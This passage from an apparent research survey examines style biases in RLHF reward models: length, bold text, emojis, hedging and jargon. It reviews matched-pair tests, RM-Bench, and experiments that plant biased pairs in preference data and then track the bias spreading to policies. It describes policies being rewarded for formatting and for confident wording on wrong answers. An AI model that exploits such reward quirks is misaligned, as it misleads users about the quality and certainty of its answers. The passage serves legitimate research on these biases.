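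Differences between chatbots don't fully explain the preference for length. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same chatbot, and the longer one still tended to score higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation. But PRISM's answers were short by current standards, with a median of 57 words. The French votes suggest that extra length matters most when answers are short, so the PRISM figure probably overstates how much people would reward padding in a long modern answer.

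Chen, Zheng and Zhu then tested whether people who valued a quality more also rewarded it more. They chose a feature of the text to stand for each quality. On average, a higher stated priority changed the weight on the matching feature by only 0.09 rating points, which was not distinguishable from zero. But the features were crude. For factual accuracy, they counted numbers and capitalised words. When they instead used other participants' impressions of each chatbot, the average rose to 0.93 and was clearly positive, meaning that people who cared more than others about a quality did give higher ratings to chatbots that others perceived as having it.

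Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. Nobody checked the answers, so the longer ones may really have contained more facts. If they didn't, labellers asked to reward factual accuracy could still end up rewarding length.

People's comments revealed more about their preference for length than their stated priorities did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The preference for length therefore varies between people, but a standard reward model learns a single score for everyone.

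### Human votes compared with GPT-4's labels

Developers often use labels from a model judge instead of human choices, and the judge's preferences may differ from people's. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared 49,865 human votes from Chatbot Arena with 169,927 choices by GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers with a reference model's. They counted how many preferred and rejected answers had each feature.

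| Feature | Human votes: preferred | Human votes: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.61% | 4.54% | 42.76% | 16.78% |
| Lists | 38.84% | 31.67% | 61.73% | 49.96% |
| Emojis | 0.73% | 0.62% | 1.99% | 1.40% |
| Links | 1.20% | 1.08% | 1.58% | 1.32% |

The answers people preferred were also about 20% longer, and those GPT-4 preferred were about 36% longer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour bold text and lists, GPT-4 more strongly, and that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links.

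The emoji finding rests on small numbers. The human percentages correspond to roughly 364 preferred and 309 rejected answers with emojis, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The human votes seem to show little or no preference for emojis, and GPT-4's votes a somewhat larger one. In another dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately, and emojis appeared in 1.08% of its preferred answers and 1.00% of its rejected ones. GPT-4's preference for emojis may therefore depend partly on its instructions.

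These raw counts also do not control for which chatbot wrote the answer. If a strong chatbot uses many links, links will appear more often in winning answers even if no judge cares about them.

The French votes showed a small but statistically clear preference for emojis, at +3.5%. But when Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) added emojis and emotional tone to LMArena's style control in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, they found a weight of −0.004 for emojis, which is practically zero. Very positive tone had a weight of 0.029 and neutral tone −0.026. The adjustment lowered the ranks of several expressive chatbots, including an experimental version of Llama 4.

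The tone measure may account for some of the disagreement. Cheerful answers probably contain more emojis, so a regression that includes tone can attribute the combined effect to cheerfulness and none of it to emojis. The French regression did not include tone. The two studies also scaled their differences in different ways, so the sizes of their estimates are not directly comparable.

The kinds of requests visitors make may also matter. On the French arena, emojis were associated with 11.5% higher odds in writing tasks but only 0.9% in explanations, an estimate not distinguishable from zero. These figures are tentative because a rough keyword search sorted the prompts. An arena with more requests for social media posts would show a stronger preference for emojis even if its visitors had the same tastes. The votes that Zhang and colleagues counted also came from a time when emojis were rare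 in chatbots' answers. No experiment has varied emojis alone across these groups of voters, so we can't choose between the explanations.

### Is a preference for style an error?

People disagree about whether voters who favour formatted answers are making a mistake. Surge AI, which sells human feedback data and so has a commercial interest in paid, careful labelling, argues that they are. It says visitors to LMArena skim for a couple of seconds and pick whatever looks impressive, so a chatbot can climb the ranking with long answers, bold headers and emojis even when its facts are wrong. This picture of voters is harsher than the evidence supports, although the weaker association between bold text and votes in longer conversations is compatible with it.

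Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew where the errors were. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated some answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. That ranking is hard to defend when someone has asked a factual question, because they can read past a grammatical mistake but may not notice a false claim.

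The opposing view is that layout is part of what makes an answer good. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and others, covering 103 studies and 12,201 participants, on headings, emphasis and similar cues in teaching materials. On average, the cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Readers who prefer a well-organised answer may be choosing the one they will understand better. The French votes also show some signs that visitors judge formatting by its use. Code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds for programming requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing tasks.

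Experts also prefer longer answers, though less strongly than non-experts. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how far human choices agreed with various traits, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means complete agreement. In MultiPref, a dataset with both expert and non-expert labels, the figure for longer answers was 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert labels, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Experts also favoured structured formatting slightly less than non-experts did. If inattention explained most of these preferences, the two groups would probably differ more, though experts can be inattentive as well.

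On general arena votes, Findeis and colleagues found 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for length and 0.11 for factual correctness, as judged by a language model. The measure shrinks when few pairs of answers differ in a trait, and many pairs are probably equally correct, so these figures don't mean that voters value formatting above correctness.

The two views are largely compatible. It is reasonable to choose the better-organised of two correct answers, but a visitor who chooses a well-organised wrong answer over a plain correct one has probably been misled. Both votes increase the weight on formatting. Arenas don't record which answers were correct, so a regression on their votes can't show how many votes are of each kind.

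Even if every vote were reasonable, a preference for certain formats could cause problems in training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy can change the format of its responses much more easily than it can improve their content.

The regressions also can't show how votes would change if someone added bold text to an answer and changed nothing else. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression would attribute some of the benefit of the reasoning to length. Controlling for which chatbot wrote the answer doesn't solve this, because the same chatbot may write and format more when it knows the answer.

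Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas randomly vary the formatting of answers while keeping the content fixed. This would show whether the formatting itself changes votes, and whether it matters less in longer conversations. To find out whether the votes were mistaken, researchers would also need to test the voters, for example by asking them afterwards what the answer said and whether it was true.

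## Tests with matched pairs of answers

That experiment is much easier to run on a reward model than on an arena. A researcher takes an answer, changes one style feature without changing the content, and has the reward model score both versions, which form a matched pair. Over many pairs, the researcher counts how often the version with the feature scores higher, with a tie counting as half a win. If the feature has no effect on the score, this win rate should be close to 50%. With 200 pairs, it would fall between about 43% and 57% in 19 tests out of 20.

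A feature with a high win rate raises the score consistently, but not necessarily by much. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for bold text and the two answers are otherwise equal. The bold version then wins every time, but at β = 0.1 training would multiply the odds of bold text by only e^0.1, or about 1.1. With a bonus of 0.64, the bold version would also win every time, but training would multiply the odds by about 600.

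### Bold text and emojis

Zhang and colleagues collected answers to Chatbot Arena prompts from seven chat models, picked out those with a particular feature and removed that feature, which gave them 200 pairs for each feature. They then tested GPT-4 Turbo and six open models. The table shows how often the version with the feature won.

| Model | How it judges | Bold text | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
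| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Writes a verdict on two answers | 99.25% | 97.25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Model judge | 89.5% | 86.75% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Compares two answers directly | 97% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Combines scores for several qualities | 98% | 55% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | Bradley–Terry score | 77.5% | 28% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | Score computed from a DPO policy | 37.5% | 26.5% |
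| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Bradley–Terry score | 95.5% | 15% |

Six of the seven favoured bold text, most of them almost every time. Their views on emojis ranged from near-total preference to strong dislike. GPT-4 Turbo clearly favoured emojis when the content was fixed, which had been uncertain from the raw counts of GPT-4's choices.

The emoji preference seems to come mostly from the training data. Four of the models share the Llama 3 8B base, yet their win rates for emojis range from 15% to 70.5%. Zhang and colleagues report that FsfairX favours the features that were more common among the preferred answers in its training data, which did not include emojis. But a model's preferences don't always match its training data. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, where emojis were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, yet it favoured the version without them in nearly three pairs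 out of four. Zhang and colleagues also tested the cause more directly by planting biased pairs in training data.

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to reduce several known biases. It has a lower win rate than FsfairX for bold text but a higher one for lists, at 84% compared with 68.5%.

All these pairs began with an answer that already had the feature. A policy in training may instead add emojis to answers that had none. Emojis probably suit a birthday message better than an explanation of tax law, so removing them from the message may affect the score differently from adding them to the explanation. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that the effect of removing a feature can differ substantially from the effect of adding it.

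### Rewriting an answer twice

Bold text is easy to remove by deleting the asterisks that mark it. To make an answer longer, vaguer or more flattering, researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite it, and the rewrite may change other things too.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews clean. They then used FsfairX to estimate the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be zero. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling without being asked. The new version scored −5.6, so a simple comparison would suggest that the opening vowel had lowered the score by 2 points.

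Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o put the opening vowel back and kept the correct spelling, and the score stayed at −5.6. For an answer that starts with the feature, the two estimates are:

one rewrite: r(original) − r(rewrite without the feature) = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

two rewrites: r(second rewrite, with the feature restored) − r(rewrite without the feature) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

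GPT-4o rewrote both texts in the second comparison, so its tendency to correct spelling affects them equally. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from one rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

The errors cancel on average if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions and the effect of those changes on the score does not depend on the feature under test. Spelling corrections meet the first condition. Changes to the facts may not when the feature is length, because a model tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one.

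Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models of the time. Comparing ordinary long and short answers gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than rewriting answers twice did. They suggest that reported length bias may come mainly from the simpler comparison. OffsetBias's improvement in handling length also looked smaller when answers were rewritten twice, and its training may have introduced a penalty for complex answers.

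### Preferences that people do not share

A reward model with a win rate far from 50% may be predicting what readers want. To check this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues showed people the same matched pairs (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025). They used double rewriting to vary five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. In the jargon example, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

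The researchers tested four reward models and three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Some of this disagreement must come from noise in the human judgments, since each majority was drawn from only three people.

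The features with the highest win rates were not always the ones on which reward models and people disagreed most. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at only about 15% of pairs, so people must usually have preferred the structured version too. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The model judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

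Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured each feature automatically, for example by counting tokens for length, and correlated the difference between the two answers in a pair with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward model, which favoured the features, and −0.12 for people, who slightly disfavoured them.

To look for the cause, they examined 2,500 preference pairs from the public Skywork collection, the source of the training data for all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The list bonus of 0.64 in the running example comes from this figure. When only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time.

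Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that standard training magnifies small imbalances in the data. Some of this apparent magnification comes from how the test counts wins. A reward model that added exactly 0.64 to a list's score would correctly predict that 65.5% of people choose the list, but it would also score the list higher in every matched pair. Its win rate would therefore be 100%, even though it had not exaggerated people's preference for lists.

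That can't explain why people and reward models differed so much over jargon. More likely, jargon came with better content in the training data, as lists did in the example of the careful writers. When the researchers added jargon without changing the substance, people no longer had that reason to choose the answer with jargon, but the reward models still scored it higher.

### Length and hedging when one answer is wrong

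Pairs with equal content can't show whether a style bias is strong enough to outweigh an error. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they took a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) by the same language model. They then had the model expand the correct solution, which brought its average length to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

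| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar. Its 83.7% in the second column comes from favouring the longer text. The four newer models could distinguish them, but scored 7.5 to 25 percentage points lower when the correct solution was wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length, which seems to have created the opposite bias.

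Some penalty for padding is reasonable, since few people want a 477-word answer to a school problem, but the penalty often put a wrong solution ahead of a right one. The wordy versions also came from a single rewrite by a fairly small model, so they may have been worse in other ways.

A reward model can penalise padding and still give higher scores to longer answers in ordinary data. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, scores from the Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length. The longer answers may have scored higher because they contained more information.

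Fein and colleagues also tested hedging, using multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. One version of an answer began "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a plain wrong answer. A hedged wrong answer is better than a plain one because it warns the reader.

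When an answer was wrong, the reward models favoured the confident version over the hedged one in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Hedging only the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in ranking it above a plain wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The older DeBERTa model lost 9.4 points, and the four newer ones lost between 22.6 and 30.6. On the GSM8K questions, the Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B ranked a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for confident wording even when its answer was a guess.

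### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench*, the most widely used test of this kind, to vary correctness and style independently. It has more than 1,300 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct and an incorrect answer. In mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers and used known solutions or software tests to separate the correct from the incorrect. For general knowledge, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors, and people checked the results.

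GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues group them into three conditions:

- **Easy:** the correct answer has the more elaborate style, so a preference for style helps.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
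- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that judged only content would do equally well in all three. In one example, an open reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat that used quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong, and it scored 4.47. The wrong version scored 4.66 when it had an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

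The table gives accuracy in each condition, starting with the best overall model in the 2024 results.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
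| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, larger dataset (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

In 2024 the leading model did worse than chance in the hard condition. Its hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. By a rough calculation, a more elaborate style was worth about as much as being correct. If the differences between scores follow a normal distribution, the model's 74.7% accuracy in the normal condition means that correctness was worth about 0.67 standard deviations. Moving from the normal to the easy condition added another 0.56, and moving from normal to hard subtracted 0.75.

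Unlike some other models, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct favoured plainer answers, since it scored 57.5% in the easy condition and 69.4% in the hard one.

Some of the drop in the hard condition may reflect a reasonable preference for detail. In the general-knowledge part, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones about 400 or more. A reader might prefer a full answer with one mistake over a single correct sentence. This explanation doesn't apply to mathematics, where the wrong answer reaches the wrong result and even the short versions average about 320 tokens.

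The later scores come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models trained on 26 million selected preference pairs. The best one was also trained on pairs discarded during selection, with their labels reversed. By the same rough calculation, correctness raised this model's scores about eight times as much as a more elaborate style did. The smallest model in the family, trained on the same kind of data, was still only slightly more accurate than chance in the hard condition.

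Other methods can also score highly. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives a general language model a reusable set of evaluation instructions. It reports an average of 91.5% over the three conditions with a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 84.2% for a larger model from the same family.

Many recent models remain far behind. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare ten fairly small reward models that write an assessment before choosing an answer. The models' average scores range from 66.2% to 75.7%, and most do worst on code. Writing an assessment may not make a model attend to content, because if training rewards only the final choice, the model can choose by length or style and then write reasons to fit.

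Training on the older data still produces the older bias. For *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on the unmodified Skywork collection from 2024, as the baseline for a proposed fix. The model scored 87.6% in the easy condition, 70.6% in the normal one and 42.4% in the hard one. These scores are close to those of the 2024 leader, which started from a different language model.

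RM-Bench covers only length and Markdown, so a high score doesn't rule out other style biases. The Skywork-V2 model that reached 86.5% in the hard condition also ranked hedged correct answers below confident wrong ones in most of Fein and colleagues' GSM8K pairs.

### Credit for a turn of phrase

A style bias can also involve a single phrase. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the construction "X rather than Y". The construction was about seven times as frequent in a sample of language-technology papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019, and recent GPT models used it even more often. The researchers wanted to know whether reward models give higher scores to answers that contain it.

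The test used 424 sentences containing the phrase "rather than" and two altered versions of each. One left out the "rather than Y" clause, and the other replaced it with a clause of the same length that drew no contrast. Four Skywork-V2 reward models scored each version as a reply to a request for the next sentence of the paper.

The original answer scored higher than the shortened version in 76–89% of cases, depending on the model. This alone is weak evidence about the phrase's effect, because deleting a clause also removes words and content. The replacement clause raised the score by 54–70% as much as the original clause did. But the original answer still scored higher than the one with the replacement clause in 67–71% of cases, and differences in emotional tone did not explain the gap.

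Zamaraeva and colleagues caution that, with only one replacement per sentence, they can't separate the effect of the contrast from that of whatever else the original clause contributed. All four models come from one family, and only two of them clearly favoured the original over the replacement in the sentences from 2019. Still, three of the four gave extra reward to the clauses that one of the two human readers had marked as annoying, though no such pattern appeared for the other reader.

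### What the tests leave open about training

Matched pairs can test only the features that someone thinks to vary. Fein and colleagues looked for a less obvious bias by measuring how closely answers resembled the writing of ten language models, and whether that resemblance correlated with reward. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but for each reward model, resemblance to some of the language models had a correlation with reward of 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value. A matched pair for this bias would be hard to build, because nobody can list everything that makes a text sound like a particular model.

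The tests also don't show what a policy would do under training. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a policy trained on its scores. One reason is that the outcome depends on the starting policy. If a reward model gives emojis a bonus of 0.3 and β is 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of emojis by about 20. A policy that starts with emojis in 10% of its answers would end up using them in 69%, while one that starts at 0.1% would reach only 2%. A matched-pair test would give the same result in both cases.

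Matched pairs can also miss effects that appear only in extreme cases. For example, a test that only removes emojis from normal answers can't show how a reward model would score an answer with an emoji after every word.

To test conditions closer to real use, Fein and colleagues had a policy write 64 answers to each prompt and measured how reward varied with length. Before any correction, the average absolute correlation within a prompt was only 0.10 on general requests and 0.076 on GSM8K. Picking the highest-scoring answer would therefore favour longer or shorter answers only mildly. Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure repeatedly, so its effect could be larger.

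Liu and colleagues compared the RM-Bench scores of four reward models, each fitted to a different preference dataset, with the performance of policies that other researchers had trained against them using PPO. When a reward model did better on general knowledge in the hard condition, its policy's score on a chatbot benchmark fell less after an adjustment for length and Markdown. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, the correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and the policy's performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. Because the comparison covers only four reward models, it is weak evidence that a better result on matched pairs leads to a better policy.

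## Experiments that plant a style bias in the training data

Researchers can test more directly how preference data affects a policy's style by altering the data. They plant a style bias of known size, train a reward model on the altered data, and train a policy on the reward model's scores. If two runs differ only in the planted examples, any consistent difference in their results comes from those examples.

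### A few hundred pairs are enough

Zhang and colleagues selected 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback in which one answer had a clearly higher quality score and deleted the examples containing the format under study. They then added matched pairs whose labels always favoured the formatted version. They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from the chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct, and measured its win rates on matched pairs.

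| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold text | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not given | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists together | 83.0% | 80.0% |

If these percentages are of the 71,600 pairs, 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% is about 500, so about 100 pairs were enough to create most of the preference for lists.

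So few examples can have this effect because nothing else in the data contradicts them. After the deletions, only the planted pairs contain bold text, and the bold answer is preferred in all of them. The two answers in each pair are otherwise identical, so the reward model can lower its loss on these pairs only by scoring bold text higher. In ordinary data, some bold answers lose, so 500 extra pairs would probably matter less. The researchers also built the test pairs in the same way as the planted ones, which makes the bias as easy as possible to detect.

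In the first row, the reward model slightly favoured bold text after training on data without any. This may be chance, since 57.5% is only just outside the range expected from an unbiased model on 200 pairs. In a later run, Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair containing bold text or lists, and the win rate for bold was 49.0%. But that run deleted 57% of the pairs, so the two models aren't strictly comparable. The preference could also come from the starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already uses a lot of bold text and may represent it as part of a polished answer. If the reward model learned to favour polish from other signs, such as clear headings, it could then favour bold text too.

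Length presents a similar puzzle. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Skywork pairs in which the preferred answers were on average 84 tokens shorter than the rejected ones. The model's scores on RM-Bench still correlated with length at 0.53. A few very long rejected answers could explain the average difference, so the preferred answer may have been the longer one in the typical pair.

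In the same paper, the researchers planted a bias with less consistent labels. They added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 80% of the training pairs, and in 70% of those pairs it went to the preferred answer. Adding the phrase to only the rejected answers in the test pairs then lowered the reward model's accuracy from 86.4% to 79.7%. When the phrase had instead gone to the rejected answer in 70% of the altered training pairs, adding it to rejected test answers raised accuracy from 82.3% to 90.7%. These effects are modest for such a heavily altered dataset. A 70% win rate corresponds to a Bradley–Terry bonus of only about 0.85, which can reverse a ranking only when the two answers' scores were already close.

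### A bias that no labeller holds

Planted labels that always favour bold text imitate a labeller who likes bold text. The theory above also predicted that a reward model could credit a feature merely because better answers tend to have it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested this prediction with the word "AI". They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that mentioned AI or poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the policy's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

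When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41% of GPT-4.1's preference pairs, only the chosen answer contained the word, compared with 0.12% where only the rejected answer did. People who labelled a sample produced a similar imbalance, at 36% and 1.3%. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's pairs scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched pairs, by an average of 0.61 points.

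Before training, the policy used the word in 19.4% of its answers, and both PPO and DPO raised this to nearly 100%. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. Under the exponential tilting formula with β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.61 would similarly take a feature from 19.4% to 99%.

The word also became more common when Hahm and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling with outside reward models that had no preference for it, so the original reward model's bias was not the only cause. Any reward for quality favours the word if the policy uses it mainly in its good answers. When they made answers with and without the word similar in quality, the increase disappeared.

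### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues first used their biased reward models for offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs. The starting policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts. A reward model ranked the five answers to each prompt, and the highest and lowest became a preference pair. All four reward models, including the one without planted pairs, increased the policy's use of bold text and lists. Planting bold pairs increased the use of bold text further.

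For a clearer comparison, they switched to a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely used bold text. Dong and colleagues had trained it to imitate example answers. The reward model was the one with both planted biases. Offline DPO trained on all 60,000 prompts at once. Iterative DPO used the same number of reward-model queries but split the prompts into three rounds, and the policy from each round wrote the answers for the next. They also trained a policy with PPO, which samples new answers throughout training. The last three columns show accuracy on school mathematics, harder mathematics and programming.

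| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.37% | 27.0% | 76.9% | 30.0% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% | 30.7% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 30.6% | 64.0% |

Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100, compared with 12 for offline DPO. Accuracy changed by less than four percentage points in every case, and did not always rise. The iterative policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Its answers may have become more helpful in ways that mathematics and programming tests don't measure. Formatting may also explain some of the rise, because GPT-4 is the judge on AlpacaEval and GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured bold text in the matched-pair tests.

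Ordinary preference data can also produce this result, without a deliberate attack. Zhang and colleagues list a policy that Dong and colleagues trained by iterative DPO from the same starting point, using a reward model fitted to a larger collection of such data. That policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any other policy in the table.

These results all come from models with about 8 billion parameters, because the researchers lacked the resources to run the online experiments on larger ones. They also planted only bold text and lists. Emojis would be just as easy to plant, but a policy might adopt them at a different rate.

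### Why fresh samples amplify the bias

The starting policy rarely uses bold text, which helps to explain the gap between offline and iterative DPO. If 0.37% of its answers contain bold text, and this is equally likely on every prompt, only about 1.8% of prompts will have a bold answer among their five. The reward model could then favour bold on only about 1,100 of the 60,000 prompts in the fixed set. Pairs from the other prompts would contain no information about bold, however biased the reward model is.

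Iterative DPO starts with even fewer examples, about 370 in its first 20,000 prompts. Training on them makes bold text more common. Zhang and colleagues found that the policy after one round was about as biased as the one from offline DPO, so suppose it uses bold in 4.2% of its answers. A set of five answers would then include a bold one 19% of the time, which gives about 3,900 useful comparisons in the second round. The reward model again tends to rank the bold answers first, so the policy uses bold even more often by the start of the third round. PPO repeats this cycle with each new batch.

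This account predicts that a fixed set should limit a feature's spread much less when the feature is already common, and Hahm and colleagues' results fit. In 41% of the pairs in their fixed set, one answer used the word "AI" and the other didn't, and ordinary DPO was enough to put the word in nearly every answer.

Fresh sampling also produces answers that the starting policy would hardly ever have written, such as ones with a bold phrase in every sentence. A fixed set contains almost none of these, but an online method can generate them, score them and train on them, even though the reward model was fitted without comparisons of such answers. Once nearly every answer has some bold text, its presence no longer separates the best answer from the worst, but a reward model that scores answers higher for having more bold text can still push the policy to add more.

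Part of the gap comes from weaker KL penalties. Zhang and colleagues updated the reference policy after each round, so the KL penalty in round two measured distance from the policy that round one produced. If each round reached its optimum, three rounds at β = 0.1 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.033. The PPO run began with a KL coefficient of 0.01, a tenth of the value used for DPO. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the extra bold text came from fresh samples alone.

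Fresh samples do less harm if the reward changes along with the policy. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a method that learns its reward from expert answers instead of preference pairs. With the reward frozen, the policy's answers grew longer, and their final lengths differed from the experts' by an average of about 950 tokens in one setting and 990 in another. Updating the reward throughout training reduced these differences to about 170 and 130 tokens.

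Best-of-n sampling draws many answers but never changes the policy, so earlier selections don't influence later answers. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the reward model with both planted biases. As n grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are small given that the reward model chose the bold version in 83% of matched pairs. Its bonus for bold may have been small compared with the effect of other differences between the answers on the score. Or the policy may have used bold almost always on some prompts and almost never on others, leaving little to select from.

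### Length as the only reward

In earlier experiments, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward itself. For *A Long Way to Go*, they trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD).

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" first measured how much of the reward gain came from longer answers. It grouped answers by length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Improvement within groups accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is rough because training had lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained both old and new ones. With a stronger KL penalty, the old and new answers overlapped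 more in length, and the figure was 15%.

The researchers then discarded the reward model and used this reward:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

An answer of the target length gets a reward of 1, and one that is 50% shorter or longer gets 0.5. The reward does not depend on the answer's content. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared each policy's answers with those of the starting policy. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

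| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting policy | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

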